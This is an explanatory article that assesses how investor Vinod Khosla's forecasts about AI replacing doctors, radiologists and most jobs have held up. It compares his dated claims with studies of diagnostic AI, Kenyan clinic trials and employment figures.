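# Vinod Khosla's AI forecasts and how they have held up

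## What does Khosla mean by a forecast, and how can one be scored?

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American venture capitalist who has published forecasts about artificial intelligence since 2012. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and was its first chief executive, joined the venture firm Kleiner Perkins in 1986, and founded Khosla Ventures in 2004 (Albergotti, *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, 2023). In 2019 he invested $50 million in OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, at a valuation of $1 billion. This was twice the size of any initial investment he had made in 40 years, and he wrote to his own investors to apologise for a deal he knew looked "foolhardy" (Lazarus, *OpenAI’s original VC bet*, 2026). By early 2026 OpenAI was valued at about $780 billion (Shontell, *Famed investor Vinod Khosla predicts free AI labor*, 2026), so his stake is probably worth billions.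 He also backs many health companies, including AliveCor, which takes an electrocardiogram with a phone; Zebra Medical Vision, which develops software to read scans; and Curai, which works on AI primary care.

Khosla's forecasts cover doctors, teachers, programmers, household robots and the share of all jobs that AI will be able to do. Some of the dates he gave have passed. Admirers and critics score his record very differently, in good part because they are scoring different statements.

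### Improbable events and seven generations of phone

Khosla has little faith in expert forecasts. *Plausible tomorrows* (2024), a set of his slides, opens with the line "Experts extrapolate the past". In the talk *12 Predictions For The Future of Technology* (2024), he said that experts "don't think of the improbable", and that only improbable events matter. His favourite example is electric cars. He said in Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (2017) that a 2010 report from the US Department of Energy had forecast fewer electric cars for 2035 than Tesla alone shipped in the year before the interview. He said the department had asked the big carmakers, who were thinking incrementally.

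The 2024 slides list surprises at five-year intervals, from a PC in every home (1985) through Google and the iPhone to AI (2020). The list includes only things that happened and leaves out the improbable things people proposed in 1985 that never arrived. It is therefore good evidence that surprises occur, but it doesn't help predict the next one. Khosla partly concedes this: "We just don't know which improbable is important."

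Khosla dates his forecasts by product generations, using the mobile phone as his model. His first one weighed about 20 pounds and sat on the floor of his car, and later generations included the Motorola "brick", the flip phone and the iPhone. He told Xconomy that a technology cycle takes two to three years, so seven rounds of digital medicine would take 20 years, "give or take 10". Seven rounds at that pace would take 14 to 21 years, but his margin widens the range to 10 to 30 years, or 2027 to 2047 if counted from 2017. In *20% doctor included*, Khosla (2019) turned the idea into a calendar for "Dr. Algorithm", his name for software that diagnoses and recommends treatment: version 0 in 2017, version 5 in 2030 and version 7 in 2036. Under the calendar he wrote "3 years per generation?"

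The phone analogy does explain why an early product can be laughable and still matter. Khosla also gave Gulf News, in *Aiming for the day when smartphones can diagnose*, a reason to expect software to advance faster than drug research: a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while a digital health product can go through a new version every two or three. But the phone is a single technology that Khosla picked because it succeeded, and he counted its generations afterwards. The analogy gives no reason why medicine should need seven rounds rather than four or fifteen.

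### "Speculation, not prediction"

Taken literally, Khosla's descriptions of his own forecasts leave nothing to score. In the 2017 interview he said that "you can't predict" where innovation is involved, and that he therefore calls everything he writes "speculation, not prediction". In 2013 he had called one of his best-known claims probabilistic, and in 2014 he described his forecasts in *The Reinvention of Medicine* as "directional guesses rather than precise predictions". His 110-page paper of 2016 has "speculations and musings" in its title, and one of the 2019 slides reads "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right".

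Khosla himself doesn't take it literally. Moments after the remark to Xconomy, he said he would stick with "the forecast I gave in that paper". In 2023 he described his 2012 articles on doctors and teachers to Albergotti as "my 25-year forecast". Business Today's *Fewer cars, faster flights, AI everywhere* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 he posted a list on X that began "Here are my predictions for 2050". On the Khosla Ventures website he writes that his ten or so predictions "underpin my investment philosophy". It seems fair to allow for any vagueness he stated at the time, such as a rough date, but not to treat a claim as speculation while it is in doubt and as a prediction once it starts to look good.

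One forecast shows how much leeway the vagueness gives him. In 2013 he told a conference that "in the next decade" data science and software would do more for medicine than all the biological sciences together. That made the forecast due in 2023. In the 2014 article, he said digital technologies "may" do so in "the next decade or two", which moved the date to between 2024 and 2034. In the 2019 slides, he called it a "speculation" about the next 15 to 25 years, or between 2034 and 2044. In six years, he had postponed the due date by at least eleven years.

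He also defines winning generously. He once argued his case at Rockefeller University before the heads of two large New York hospitals, and by his account their only comment was that it would take longer. "Then it's a win for me," he replied. He had succeeded in persuading sceptical hospital chiefs, but a forecast with a date is a miss if the change takes longer than predicted.

### Words, date, conditions, kind

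Scoring a forecast requires Khosla's exact words and the date he said or wrote them, taken from his own text where one exists. These determine the forecast's horizon, which is the time between that date and the date by which it should come true. If he gave a range, the forecast is late only after the range ends, so something he expected "within 10-15 years" in January 2012 is not late until January 2027.

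Khosla also attaches conditions to his forecasts. Some are specific enough to check, such as his 2012 proviso that the American Medical Association must not quash the technology politically. Others are so broad that they could excuse any failure. The 2024 slides list nine things that might slow his predictions down, including "left field events" and entrepreneurs who "may not show up". Lichtenberg reports in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026) that in July 2026 Khosla said he would "modify" Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, saying it would come true "only if the politics permits". A condition counts here if he attached it when he made the forecast and someone could find out whether it held.

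The last step is to classify the claim. A capability forecast is a claim that AI will be able to do a task or job by some date. An adoption forecast is a claim that people will use AI for it by then, and an employment forecast is a claim that nobody will be employed to do it any more. A good laboratory test can settle a capability forecast. The other two need figures on use and payrolls, where changes can come decades after the capability or never. Small differences in wording therefore matter. When Khosla says that AI will be "capable of" doing 80% of all jobs, he is making a capability forecast, though headlines often turn it into a forecast of unemployment. The wording also varies between his own documents. Music and entertainment "will be plentiful" in the slides of May 2024, but "could be plentiful" in another version of *Plausible tomorrows*.

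Evidence needs to be sorted in the same way. In 2023 Business Insider judged that Khosla had been right about automated diagnosis and, if anything, too cautious about its timing. It cited AI health start-ups that had just raised money. Funding rounds show what investors expect, but not that the software works, that clinics use it, or that anyone has lost a job to it.

### The 2012 forecast that he didn't make

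The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a website that collects dated forecasts about AI. According to its entry on Khosla, he declared in 2012 that "eighty percent of what doctors do will be replaced by technology" and that this would happen "within the next decade". The entry cites his January 2012 TechCrunch article, gives 2022 as the due date, and marks the forecast as closed, which on this site means falsified.

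Khosla Ventures' full article, *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, is online and does not contain the sentence. In the article, Khosla expected software to offer a second opinion first ("in three years? Or seven?"), then in five or ten years "bionic" help that strengthens a doctor's own judgment, and within 10 to 15 years an opinion far more accurate than the average physician's. He expected medicine to keep needing the best 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two decades. The 80% figure appears only in asides about how many doctors fall short of the top fifth and how many would be too lazy to use a patient's baseline data.

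The source of the quotation is unknown, but each half resembles something else Khosla wrote or said. The first half resembles the title of another 2012 article, his *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, and the second may echo his remark about data science. People were already paraphrasing him loosely that year. The Health Care Blog's report of his keynote, *Vinod Khosla*, had "80 Percent of Docs" in its headline, which changed his claim from a share of doctors' work to a share of doctors. *Will Technology Replace Doctors?* (Lieberman, 2012) made the same mistake about the TechCrunch article itself. Khosla's complaint that technology reporters are "English grads who don't understand English" was rude, but these errors lend it some support.

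Even if the quotation were real, the main test would be the wrong one. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions counts the forecast as false chiefly because the number of employed physicians grew. That would sink an employment forecast. A claim about "what doctors do" concerns tasks, and a hospital can hand tasks to software and still hire. (The entry's other ground, that machine learning came in only as a narrow aid, is more to the point.)

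Checking Khosla's exact words doesn't always help his record, though. VentureBeat reported that he said at a data science conference in 2013 that by 2025 machines would do "80 percent of the functions doctors do", much better and much more cheaply. That forecast is blunter than anything in the TechCrunch piece, and its date has passed. It is the one most worth listing, but the archive missed it.

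Here is how five of his statements look once sorted:

| Forecast | Made | Due | Conditions or hedges | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gives a far more accurate opinion than the average physician (Khosla Ventures) | January 2012 | 2022–2027 | Continued investment; no political block by the medical association | Capability |
| "A world mostly without doctors (at least average ones)" (Khosla Ventures) | January 2012 | "Eventually" | "More likely than not" | Employment |
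| Machines do 80% of doctors' functions (VentureBeat) | 2013 | 2025 | "Probabilistic" | Adoption |
| AI is capable of doing 80% of all jobs (Albergotti) | March 2023 | 2048 | None | Capability |
| A billion robots take over undesirable jobs (Khosla) | May 2024 | 2049 | Entrepreneurs, "aided by policy" | Adoption |

Nobody can ever mark the second one wrong, because it has no date.

### Khosla marks his own work

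Around the start of 2026, Khosla posted a thread on X that looked back at his predictions and at "the recent progress moving toward them". The fullest report of the thread, in The American Bazaar, covers seven forecasts, most paired with a line beginning "Today:".

Khosla cites companies he funds as evidence for three of the seven forecasts. He points to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users for his 2018 forecast that AI would change the structure of society, and to Replit, a service for writing software in plain language, for the forecast of a billion programmers. For the claim about data science and medicine, he named Curai, Sword Health, Abridge and Synchron, and at least the first two are his investments. His evidence for a fourth forecast, on tutors for every child, is CK-12, a non-profit that he presents alongside his companies on his website. The evidence for the other three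 comes from elsewhere: an AI-generated singer on a Billboard radio chart, two Texas schools with AI teachers, and studies in which AI beat doctors on diagnostic accuracy and empathy.

Those studies are the best evidence in the thread, but they show what machines can do, while Khosla compared them with his forecast that machines "will replace ~80% of what doctors do". New India Abroad, in *Indian-origin billionaire Khosla’s AI forecast nears reality*, adds that the research he cited also dealt with note-taking and other clerical work, which is useful but far less than four-fifths of a doctor's job.

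He dated the 80% forecast to 2012 and gave no due date, omitting the 2025 deadline he had named in 2013. He did repeat the words "in the next decade" for the data science forecast, but didn't mention that the decade had ended in 2023. The reports also don't mention the early steps he forecast in 2012, the second opinion by 2019 at the latest and the bionic help by 2022. The only shortfall he is quoted as admitting is on programmers, where "we aren't there yet", but the slides that contain that forecast are about 2035 to 2049, so it isn't due for at least another nine years. The thread has the opposite bias to the archive's, which has only two categories, "falsified" and "open", and none for forecasts that came true.

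### Does the money count for or against him?

Lieberman called the 2012 article "the thin veneer of a VC hyping his portfolio companies". The suspicion is reasonable, because a forecast that phones and software will take over diagnosis helps anyone who sells phone-based diagnosis, even when he discloses his investments. Khosla is open about the link. He said in the article that he had invested in Jawbone, whose wristband he was praising, and he ended the 2013 talk by asking data scientists for their CVs and entrepreneurs for their business plans. Lichtenberg likewise points out that Khosla and Musk both have deep financial stakes in AI delivering what they say it will.

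His defenders count this in his favour. Gadget Review's *What Silicon Valley Isn't Telling You About AI's Future* contrasts most futurists, who "merely talk", with Khosla, who puts billions behind what he says. That is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, since an investor who makes the largest initial investment of his career, and apologises for it in advance, presumably believes what he says.

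His investments are much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a venture investor can profit from unlikely bets. Khosla told Albergotti that the most an investor can lose is the stake, while the gain can be enormous, so "the probability of success almost doesn't matter". If a win returns a hundred times the money, the bet is worth making at any chance above one in a hundred. His $50 million therefore shows that he thought OpenAI might succeed, but very little about how likely he thought it was, and nothing about whether AI would be able to do a given job by a given year. Shontell treats successful investments as accurate forecasts when she lists his early bets, from OpenAI to DoorDash, and concludes that his record of "accurately predicting the future has been pretty good". Khosla told MIT Technology Review, in *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014), that he doesn't mind failing. A venture investor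 can be wrong about most companies and still grow rich on a few, but a forecaster who is wrong that often has a bad record.

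## Were his forecasts about AI doctors and radiologists right?

Khosla's medical forecasts are among his oldest, and several of their dates have passed. In a January 2012 TechCrunch article, he predicted software second opinions by 2019 at the latest, "bionic" assistance to doctors by 2022 at the latest, and, by January 2027 at the latest, a phone that gives an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's. The New Atlantis dated that last forecast to "around 2022", omitting the later part of his range.

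His two conditions, continued investment and no political block by the American Medical Association, both held. Investors put large sums into AI, and the association never stopped people from asking chatbots about their symptoms.

### Watson, Jawbone and the early steps

Khosla's main example in 2012 was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy. He argued in an article on the Khosla Ventures website that, with enough data, 90% of medical diagnosis is easier than Jeopardy. But in 2018 the news site Stat reported on internal documents that showed Watson Health recommending wrong or unsafe treatments, as Dworetzky (2019) recalls in *Silicon Valley investor paints dire picture for future of radiologists*. IBM sold much of Watson Health in 2022.

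By 2017 Khosla had disowned Watson, telling Xconomy that it "is not A.I., it's statistics", and that "you don't need intelligence to win Jeopardy". He may well be right, but if so, Watson's Jeopardy victory was never evidence that machines would soon diagnose patients, which is how he had used it in 2012.

Khosla expected the Jawbone wristband he praised in the same article to track his heart rate and breathing "within a few years". Jawbone went into liquidation in 2017, but other companies' watches now do this, so he was right about the function but wrong about which company would provide it. That mistake hardly counts against him, since he wrote in December 2012 that perhaps 90% of the innovators in this field would fail. AliveCor did better, and Khosla told Xconomy that by 2017 its average patient was taking 200 electrocardiograms a year.

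Khosla predicted software that would take a patient's test results and list what the doctor might have missed. General chatbots can now do this, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in late 2022, nearly four years after the latest date he had allowed.

Khosla pushed back his own date for bionic assistance. In the 2014 TechCrunch article, he expected it "during the next decade", and two years later, in *"20-Percent Doctor Included" & Dr. Algorithm* (Khosla, 2016), he again gave it a decade. In his March 2019 slides, he assigned AI assistants for psychiatrists, oncologists and cardiologists to versions 3 and 4 of Dr. Algorithm, which he dated to 2024 and 2027. Those dates look about right. He also did well with version 2, which was due in 2023 and was to answer clinical questions "on the fly". ChatGPT was released about a month before that year began. The 2019 forecasts had much shorter horizons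 than those of 2012, so they should have been easier.

### More accurate than the average physician?

Khosla's "far more accurate" forecast runs until January 2027, but in tests on written cases it is already true or close to true, depending on what "far" means.

In April 2026 the journal *Science* published a comparison of an AI model with physicians that included 76 real emergency cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), the model beat two experienced physicians using only the electronic records available at the time. The gap was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model's triage diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

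*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* (2026) compared five models with 15 junior emergency doctors on the records of 154 patients at a hospital in China. DeepSeek-V3 got 90.0% of the main diagnoses right, ChatGPT-4o 86.0% and the junior doctors 77.5%. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which chooses tests as well as making diagnoses, has also outperformed generalist physicians on two sets of cases, at a lower estimated testing cost. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that these were simulations, not consultations with real patients.

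In the *Science* cases, the model missed roughly a quarter to a third fewer diagnoses than the physicians. In the Chinese cases, the best model made less than half as many errors as the junior doctors. Some of the models were already old when the results came out, so newer ones would probably do better.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) raises a serious objection to tests of this kind. It argues that text-only cases make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf", and compares the conclusion to saying that calculators have replaced mathematicians because they calculate faster. The objection is weaker against the *Science* study, which used real records, but somebody had already examined those patients and written down what mattered. Khosla's forecast was about a patient talking to a phone, in words like "itchy" or "buzzy". A model that reads a nurse's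 notes well may still fail to get the same facts from a frightened patient. His capability forecast has therefore come true, or nearly, when a clinician supplies the facts, but there is less evidence for it when the patient supplies them.

Peter Brodeur, a co-author of the *Science* study, told Digital Health Insights (2026), "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians."

### What happened in Kenyan clinics

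Some of the best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits and warn them of possible mistakes. This closely matches the bionic assistance Khosla described. In July 2025 OpenAI and Penda reported that, in a study of nearly 40,000 visits, the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

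Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether patients got better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers' notes were considerably better with the tool. The odds that expert reviewers found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as without it.

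The patients' results barely differed. Treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. Failures were so rare that even a good tool had little room to improve results. Individual patients can still gain a lot. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool.

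The clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and rated about 92% as safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and rejected it in 23.2%, and the experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified. Khosla could fairly blame the clinicians more than the AI, but a forecast of adoption has to account for clinicians who resist the tool's advice.

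### Eighty per cent of what?

Khosla is best known for saying that machines will take over 80% of medicine. He has worded this forecast in several ways, and the 80% doesn't always refer to the same thing.

| Said or written | 80% of what? | By when? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Doctors, as The Health Care Blog reported his talk | No date |
| December 2012 | What doctors do | "Eventually" |
| 2013 | The functions doctors do | 2025 |
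| 2014 | Physicians' medical work ("up to") | 2029–2034 |
| 2016 | Doctors' time spent on medicine ("may approach") | "A few decades" |
| March 2019 | Diagnosis, prescription and monitoring | No date |

Davis Liu, the family doctor who wrote up the August 2012 talk, wondered where the 80% figure came from. His account suggests that it came from Khosla's argument that a machine could replace 80% of doctors if its expertise reached the 80th percentile, meaning that it was better than four doctors in five. That fits the January article, which said medicine would still need only the best 10 or 20% of doctors. So the headline about "80 percent of docs" may have been closer to what Khosla said that day than his later wording suggests. By December, Khosla was using 80% to mean a share of the work instead of a share of doctors, and he did not explain why the same number applied to both.

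He later rejected the August version outright. "This is not to say 80-percent of physicians will be replaced," runs Khosla Ventures' summary of the 2016 paper, which expects doctors to concentrate on empathy and ethical choices. The arithmetic makes that hard to sustain. If machines take over four-fifths of a doctor's work, one doctor can look after five times as many patients, and a country with the same amount of illness needs a fifth as many doctors. Khosla accepts the first half of this. In 2024 he said AI would let doctors extend their care five- to tenfold, according to Battelle (2025), in *Will AI Replace Doctors?*

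Doctors could still keep their jobs if people used far more medical care once it became nearly free, or if doctors spent the hours they saved talking to patients. Khosla has predicted that doctors will have more time to talk. But in the December 2012 article he also wrote that "we'll need fewer doctors", and that nurses and social workers could comfort patients just as well.

Only the 2013 version of the forecast has reached its deadline, and it was wrong. By the end of 2025 machines were doing far less than four-fifths of what doctors do, and the tool in Nairobi was still checking a human's notes. The versions about jobs have no date, but so far the number of employed physicians has grown, as the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions points out.

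Khosla's forecast that digital technology would do more for medicine than all the biological sciences together has fared no better in its original form. The decade he gave it in 2013 included the Covid-19 vaccines, which saved millions of lives, and nothing digital did as much for patients in those years. His 2014 wording, "the next decade or two", gives him until 2034. Even then the forecast may be impossible to judge, because he never said how to measure what a science does for medicine. In the 2016 paper he also expected machine learning to guide biological experiments, so a cancer cure that biologists found with the help of software could count as either digital or biological progress.

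### "Radiologists are toast"

Khosla set his shortest deadline for radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. TechCrunch's *Rad AI, a startup that helps radiologists save time on report generation* (2024) quotes him as telling CNBC in 2017 that their job would be "obsolete" in five years. A reference in UCLA Health's *Radiology meets artificial intelligence* (2017) dates the CNBC article to 7 April 2017, so the forecast was due in April 2022. Dworetzky notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had similarly said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because software would do "a lot better" within five years.

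At a conference in Toronto in June 2019, Khosla gave a later date and used stronger language. He said that radiologists were "toast" and that any who planned to practise in ten years would be "killing patients every day". TechCrunch's original report of the talk, *Why Vinod Khosla thinks radiologists still practicing in 10 years will be 'causing deaths'*, gives ten years for radiologists and 15 for oncologists. Some other reports say he moved to 15 years. Dworetzky wrote that he "now felt the timeline would be more like 15 years", and TechCrunch repeated in 2024 that he had revised the radiologist date to as long as 15 years. Unless he said something different on another occasion, the dates are 2029 for radiologists and 2034 for oncologists.

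Khosla's 2017 statement was a forecast about employment, and it was wrong. TechCrunch reported in May 2024, two years after the deadline, that radiologists were still interpreting most scans and AI was only assisting them. The UCLA paper's advice to colleagues to "be happy and befriend machine learning" has so far been the better forecast.

The 2019 statement is mainly a forecast about what machines will be able to do. Khosla was saying that by 2029 they would be so much better than radiologists that a human reading would be dangerous, which assumes that some radiologists would still be practicing. He added later that the ten years included the time doctors and the public would need to accept the machines. That fits his slides from three months earlier, in which version 1 of the algorithms, due in 2020, already read images better than the average radiologist. The *Science* result can't settle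 whether he is right, because it concerns reasoning about text, not reading scans.

In Toronto he also said that general practitioners would become more valuable while AI overtook the specialists. In January 2012 he had expected the reverse: AI would replace the average diagnosing doctor first, and surgeons and other specialists would last "a little while" longer. The 2012 order looks more accurate at the moment, because the new models have done so well at general diagnosis.

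### Why radiologists are still at work

In May 2024, Khosla's own firm led a $50 million investment in Rad AI, whose software helps radiologists write their reports. A third of US hospital systems were using the company's products, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist-founded startup Rad AI raises $50M in Series B financing*. An algorithm that finds a lung nodule speeds up one part of a radiologist's job, but the radiologist still has to write the report, discuss it with the doctor who ordered the scan and take responsibility for it if it is wrong.

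Making scans cheaper to read can also lead doctors to order more of them. In 2017 Khosla was excited about Zebra Medical Vision, which was offering to read any image in India for a dollar. He told Xconomy that India had too few radiologists and that patients might wait a week for a report. Where patients wait that long, software shortens the wait before it replaces any radiologists. And if reading a scan takes half as long but doctors order twice as many, radiologists have as much work as before.

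Khosla prefers to blame resistance. In the December 2012 article he wrote that the traditional players would "lobby/goad/pay/intimidate doctors and regulators" into rejecting new tools. In 2014 he listed government policy and the people who stand to lose among the biggest obstacles to progress. He surely has a point, since few professions want to be replaced. But resistance can't excuse his failed forecasts, because he had named it before he set either of the dates he missed, 2022 for radiologists and 2025 for doctors. He also wrote in 2012 that the change "will happen regardless" of what the medical establishment did.

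He also predicted that resistance would push innovation towards poorer countries with few doctors, and Kenya is a fair test of this. Agweyu and colleagues write that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The AI cost four cents a patient, and the American Medical Association has no authority in Nairobi. Even there, Penda used the AI to advise its clinical officers rather than replace them.

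## How much work did he say AI would do, and by when?

Khosla also applies his 80% figure to the whole economy. The fullest version of this forecast is in Khosla Ventures' *AI*, an essay he published in September 2024. He estimated that AI could do "possibly 80% of 80% of all jobs", from farm work to chip design, within 25 years, or by 2049. He had also allowed 25 years in March 2023, so the new date was a year and a half later than the earlier one.

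He expected that for the next decade, professionals would typically oversee four or five AI "interns" and get twice as much done, so each intern would do about a fifth or a quarter of one person's work. He thought life might not feel very different for the first five years, until 2029, and that the dramatic changes would come 10 to 20 years out.

Lutz (2025), in *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*, reported a podcast interview in which Khosla said that AI would be able to do 80% of any economically valuable job "within the next five years". He had moved his date from 2049 to 2030 in about nine months. He kept the new date in a March 2026 interview, published as Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). He gave no year in his June article for the Financial Times, reprinted as Kritik Bakis' *We will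 need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026).

| Made | Claim | Due | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI is capable of doing 80% of all jobs | 2048 | Capability |
| September 2024 | AI can do "possibly" 80% of 80% of jobs | 2049 | Capability |
| July 2025 (reported) | AI will be able to do 80% of any valuable job, and 80% of all jobs | 2030 | Capability |
| March 2026 | AI will be capable of "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds" | "About 2030" | Capability |
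| June 2026 | AI "will do" 80% of the valuable work in 80% of jobs | "Faster than most believe" | Adoption |

He also grew more confident, going from "possibly" to "I'm certain" and from what AI can do to what it will do. The early wording also varies. Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quoted a sentence from the essay with "maybe more" where the full text has "possibly", and left out the 25 years. Khosla published a long and a short version, so both wordings may be his.

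He didn't explain why 25 years became five, either in the 2025 remarks that Lutz quotes or in the 2026 interview. He did say in 2025 that he had "never seen a cycle like this", but that only describes the speed of change. He was probably reacting to better models, and a forecaster should change his dates when the evidence changes. He had also written elsewhere in the essay that AI would start to take over job functions on its own "likely in the next decade", which hints at the shorter timeline. The two forecasts still need separate scores, because AI reaching the mark in 2038 would fulfill the 2024 forecast but not the 2025 one.

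### What 64% of the work would mean

When Khosla says "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs", he is multiplying 80% by 80%, which gives 64%, or a little under two-thirds. The result is a share of work, though he calls it a share of jobs.

If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, they work 4,000 hours in total. If AI can do 32 of the 40 hours in 80 of their jobs, it can do 2,560 hours, or 64% of the total. People still have to do the other 1,440 hours, which are 8 hours in each of those 80 jobs and all the hours in the remaining 20. On these numbers, AI can do most of the work but can't do any of the 80 jobs from start to finish.

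If employers combine those 1,440 hours into full-time jobs, 36 people keep their jobs and 64 lose them. If they share the hours evenly, all 100 people work 14.4 hours a week. That is close to the 15-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 for 2030, which Khosla cites in his essay. Royle points out that Keynes's forecast has yet to come true, because workers tended to fill the time they saved with more work. That could happen again. If customers wanted nearly three times as much output, all 100 people could keep working 40 hours a week.

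Khosla acknowledges this, using the example of American physicians, who together earn about $350 billion a year. If AI cut the cost of medical expertise by 90%, patients would have to use ten times as much of it for that total to stay the same, and he writes that it is "hard to know" whether they would. He thinks accountants would fare worse, since no company will want ten times as many audits. He concludes that the balance will differ by sector, so even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to predict how many jobs will be lost.

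Another problem with the 2030 date is that software alone can't do 80% of all jobs, because well over a fifth of Americans build, drive, cook, clean, lift or repair things for a living. In the 2024 essay, Khosla put robots "maybe 5-10 years behind AI software", which implies 2030 for office work and 2035 to 2040 for everything else. When he gave the 2030 date in March 2026, he still said "all jobs", but his examples were physicians, radiologists, accountants, chip designers and salespeople, and no longer included the farm and assembly-line workers from his 2024 list.

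### Headlines and actual employment forecasts

According to the headline on Lutz's article, AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030. Munis (2026) correctly reported that the jobs would be "AI-capable", but the article's headline was *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, reported the claim as Khosla made it. All three articles appeared in Fortune, the last two within three weeks of each other.

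The headlines have some basis, because Khosla does forecast the end of most employment, but he gives a later date. He said in the podcast that by 2040 "the need to work will go away". This is a forecast about income, so it would be wrong if people still had to work to pay the rent, but not if they worked because they enjoyed it.

He also told Fortune that it's "pretty unlikely a 5-year-old today will be looking for a job". Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today’s 5-year-olds*, quoted him accurately, but the headline left out "pretty unlikely" and said these children would never need a job. A child who was five in March 2026 will turn 18 in 2038 or 2039 and would finish a four-year degree around 2043, so this forecast can be checked at about the same time as the one for 2040.

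In the same interview he said that labour accounts for $15 trillion of US GDP and that this "will mostly go away", but he gave no date. If AI took over 64% of the work and employers paid nobody for it, about $9.6 trillion would go (assuming that pay is spread evenly across the work). That would be most of the $15 trillion, but only if employers used AI nearly everywhere it could do the job. TechSpot quotes a milder version from February 2026, that labour's share of the economy "will decline sharply". Government statistics track that share, so this is one of his easier employment claims to check, although he didn't say how sharply it would fall or by when.

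Khosla told Fortune that by 2040 an income of $30,000, and maybe $10,000, will buy much more than $100,000 does today. For that to happen, prices must fall by at least 70%, or 90% for the lower figure. That means deflation of at least 8% or 15% a year for the next 14 years. Khosla admits that housing is "the hardest problem". It takes about a third of American household spending, so if housing got no cheaper, a household that spends $100,000 today would still need about $33,000 even if everything else were free.

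In the June article, Khosla also makes two nearer-term forecasts: "mass underemployment" by the next decade, and 50 million Americans re-employed as micro-entrepreneurs by 2035, with AI doing their accounts, legal work and marketing. Munis reports that three months earlier, Khosla told a conference in Washington that he didn't know whether new kinds of jobs would appear.

This would be very fast by historical standards. Khosla compares it to the decline of farming, which employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and 4% in 1970, a fall of about half a percentage point a year. If people stopped doing 64% of all work between 2030 and 2040, the fall would be more than six points a year, about twelve times as fast. He accepts that AI would break with the past and argues that we should expect it to, because earlier machines made workers more productive while AI may surpass them, in which case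 retraining would help little.

Others expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Lichtenberg cites the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued in early 2026 that productivity shocks have usually expanded output and raised real incomes, and that demand for software engineers was up 11% from a year earlier. Deutsche Bank's research institute asked its own AI tool, which forecast that 92 million jobs would be lost and 170 million created by 2030. An AI tool's forecast is weak evidence for such a large claim. The historical argument is better, but Khosla's answer is that AI is the first technology that can also do the new jobs. If he is right, past cases can't settle the matter.

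### If the politics permits

Khosla makes his 2040 forecasts conditional on government policy. He told Fortune that almost everyone would be free to choose their own path by then "if government policy allows it", and he attached the same condition to Elon Musk's forecast about money. He expects 2030 to 2040 to be "really chaotic", with each country going its own way. He thinks German companies, which have workers' representatives on their boards, are very unlikely to let AI replace jobs, while Chinese companies will. His favourite example of bad policy is a German rule that shops may not use robots on Sundays because their staff have the day off.

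Comparing countries partly tests this condition. If people in the most permissive countries still need wages in 2040, politics won't be a good explanation for the missed forecast. The condition doesn't apply to the 2030 forecast, which is about what AI can do, because a parliament can stop a hospital from using an AI doctor without making the software less capable.

### Is this artificial general intelligence?

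OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Khosla's 2030 forecast comes very close to this. Sixty-four per cent is "most", "economically valuable" is his own phrase, and he said in March 2026 that AI "will do your job better". But the forecast lacks the autonomy in OpenAI's definition, because a system that does four-fifths of a job and hands the rest to a person is still something like an intern.

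Khosla doesn't use the term AGI in the 2024 essay, the March 2026 interview or the June 2026 article, so he gives no date for it under that name. In the essay, he wrote that it would be hard to predict when AI would far exceed human intelligence.

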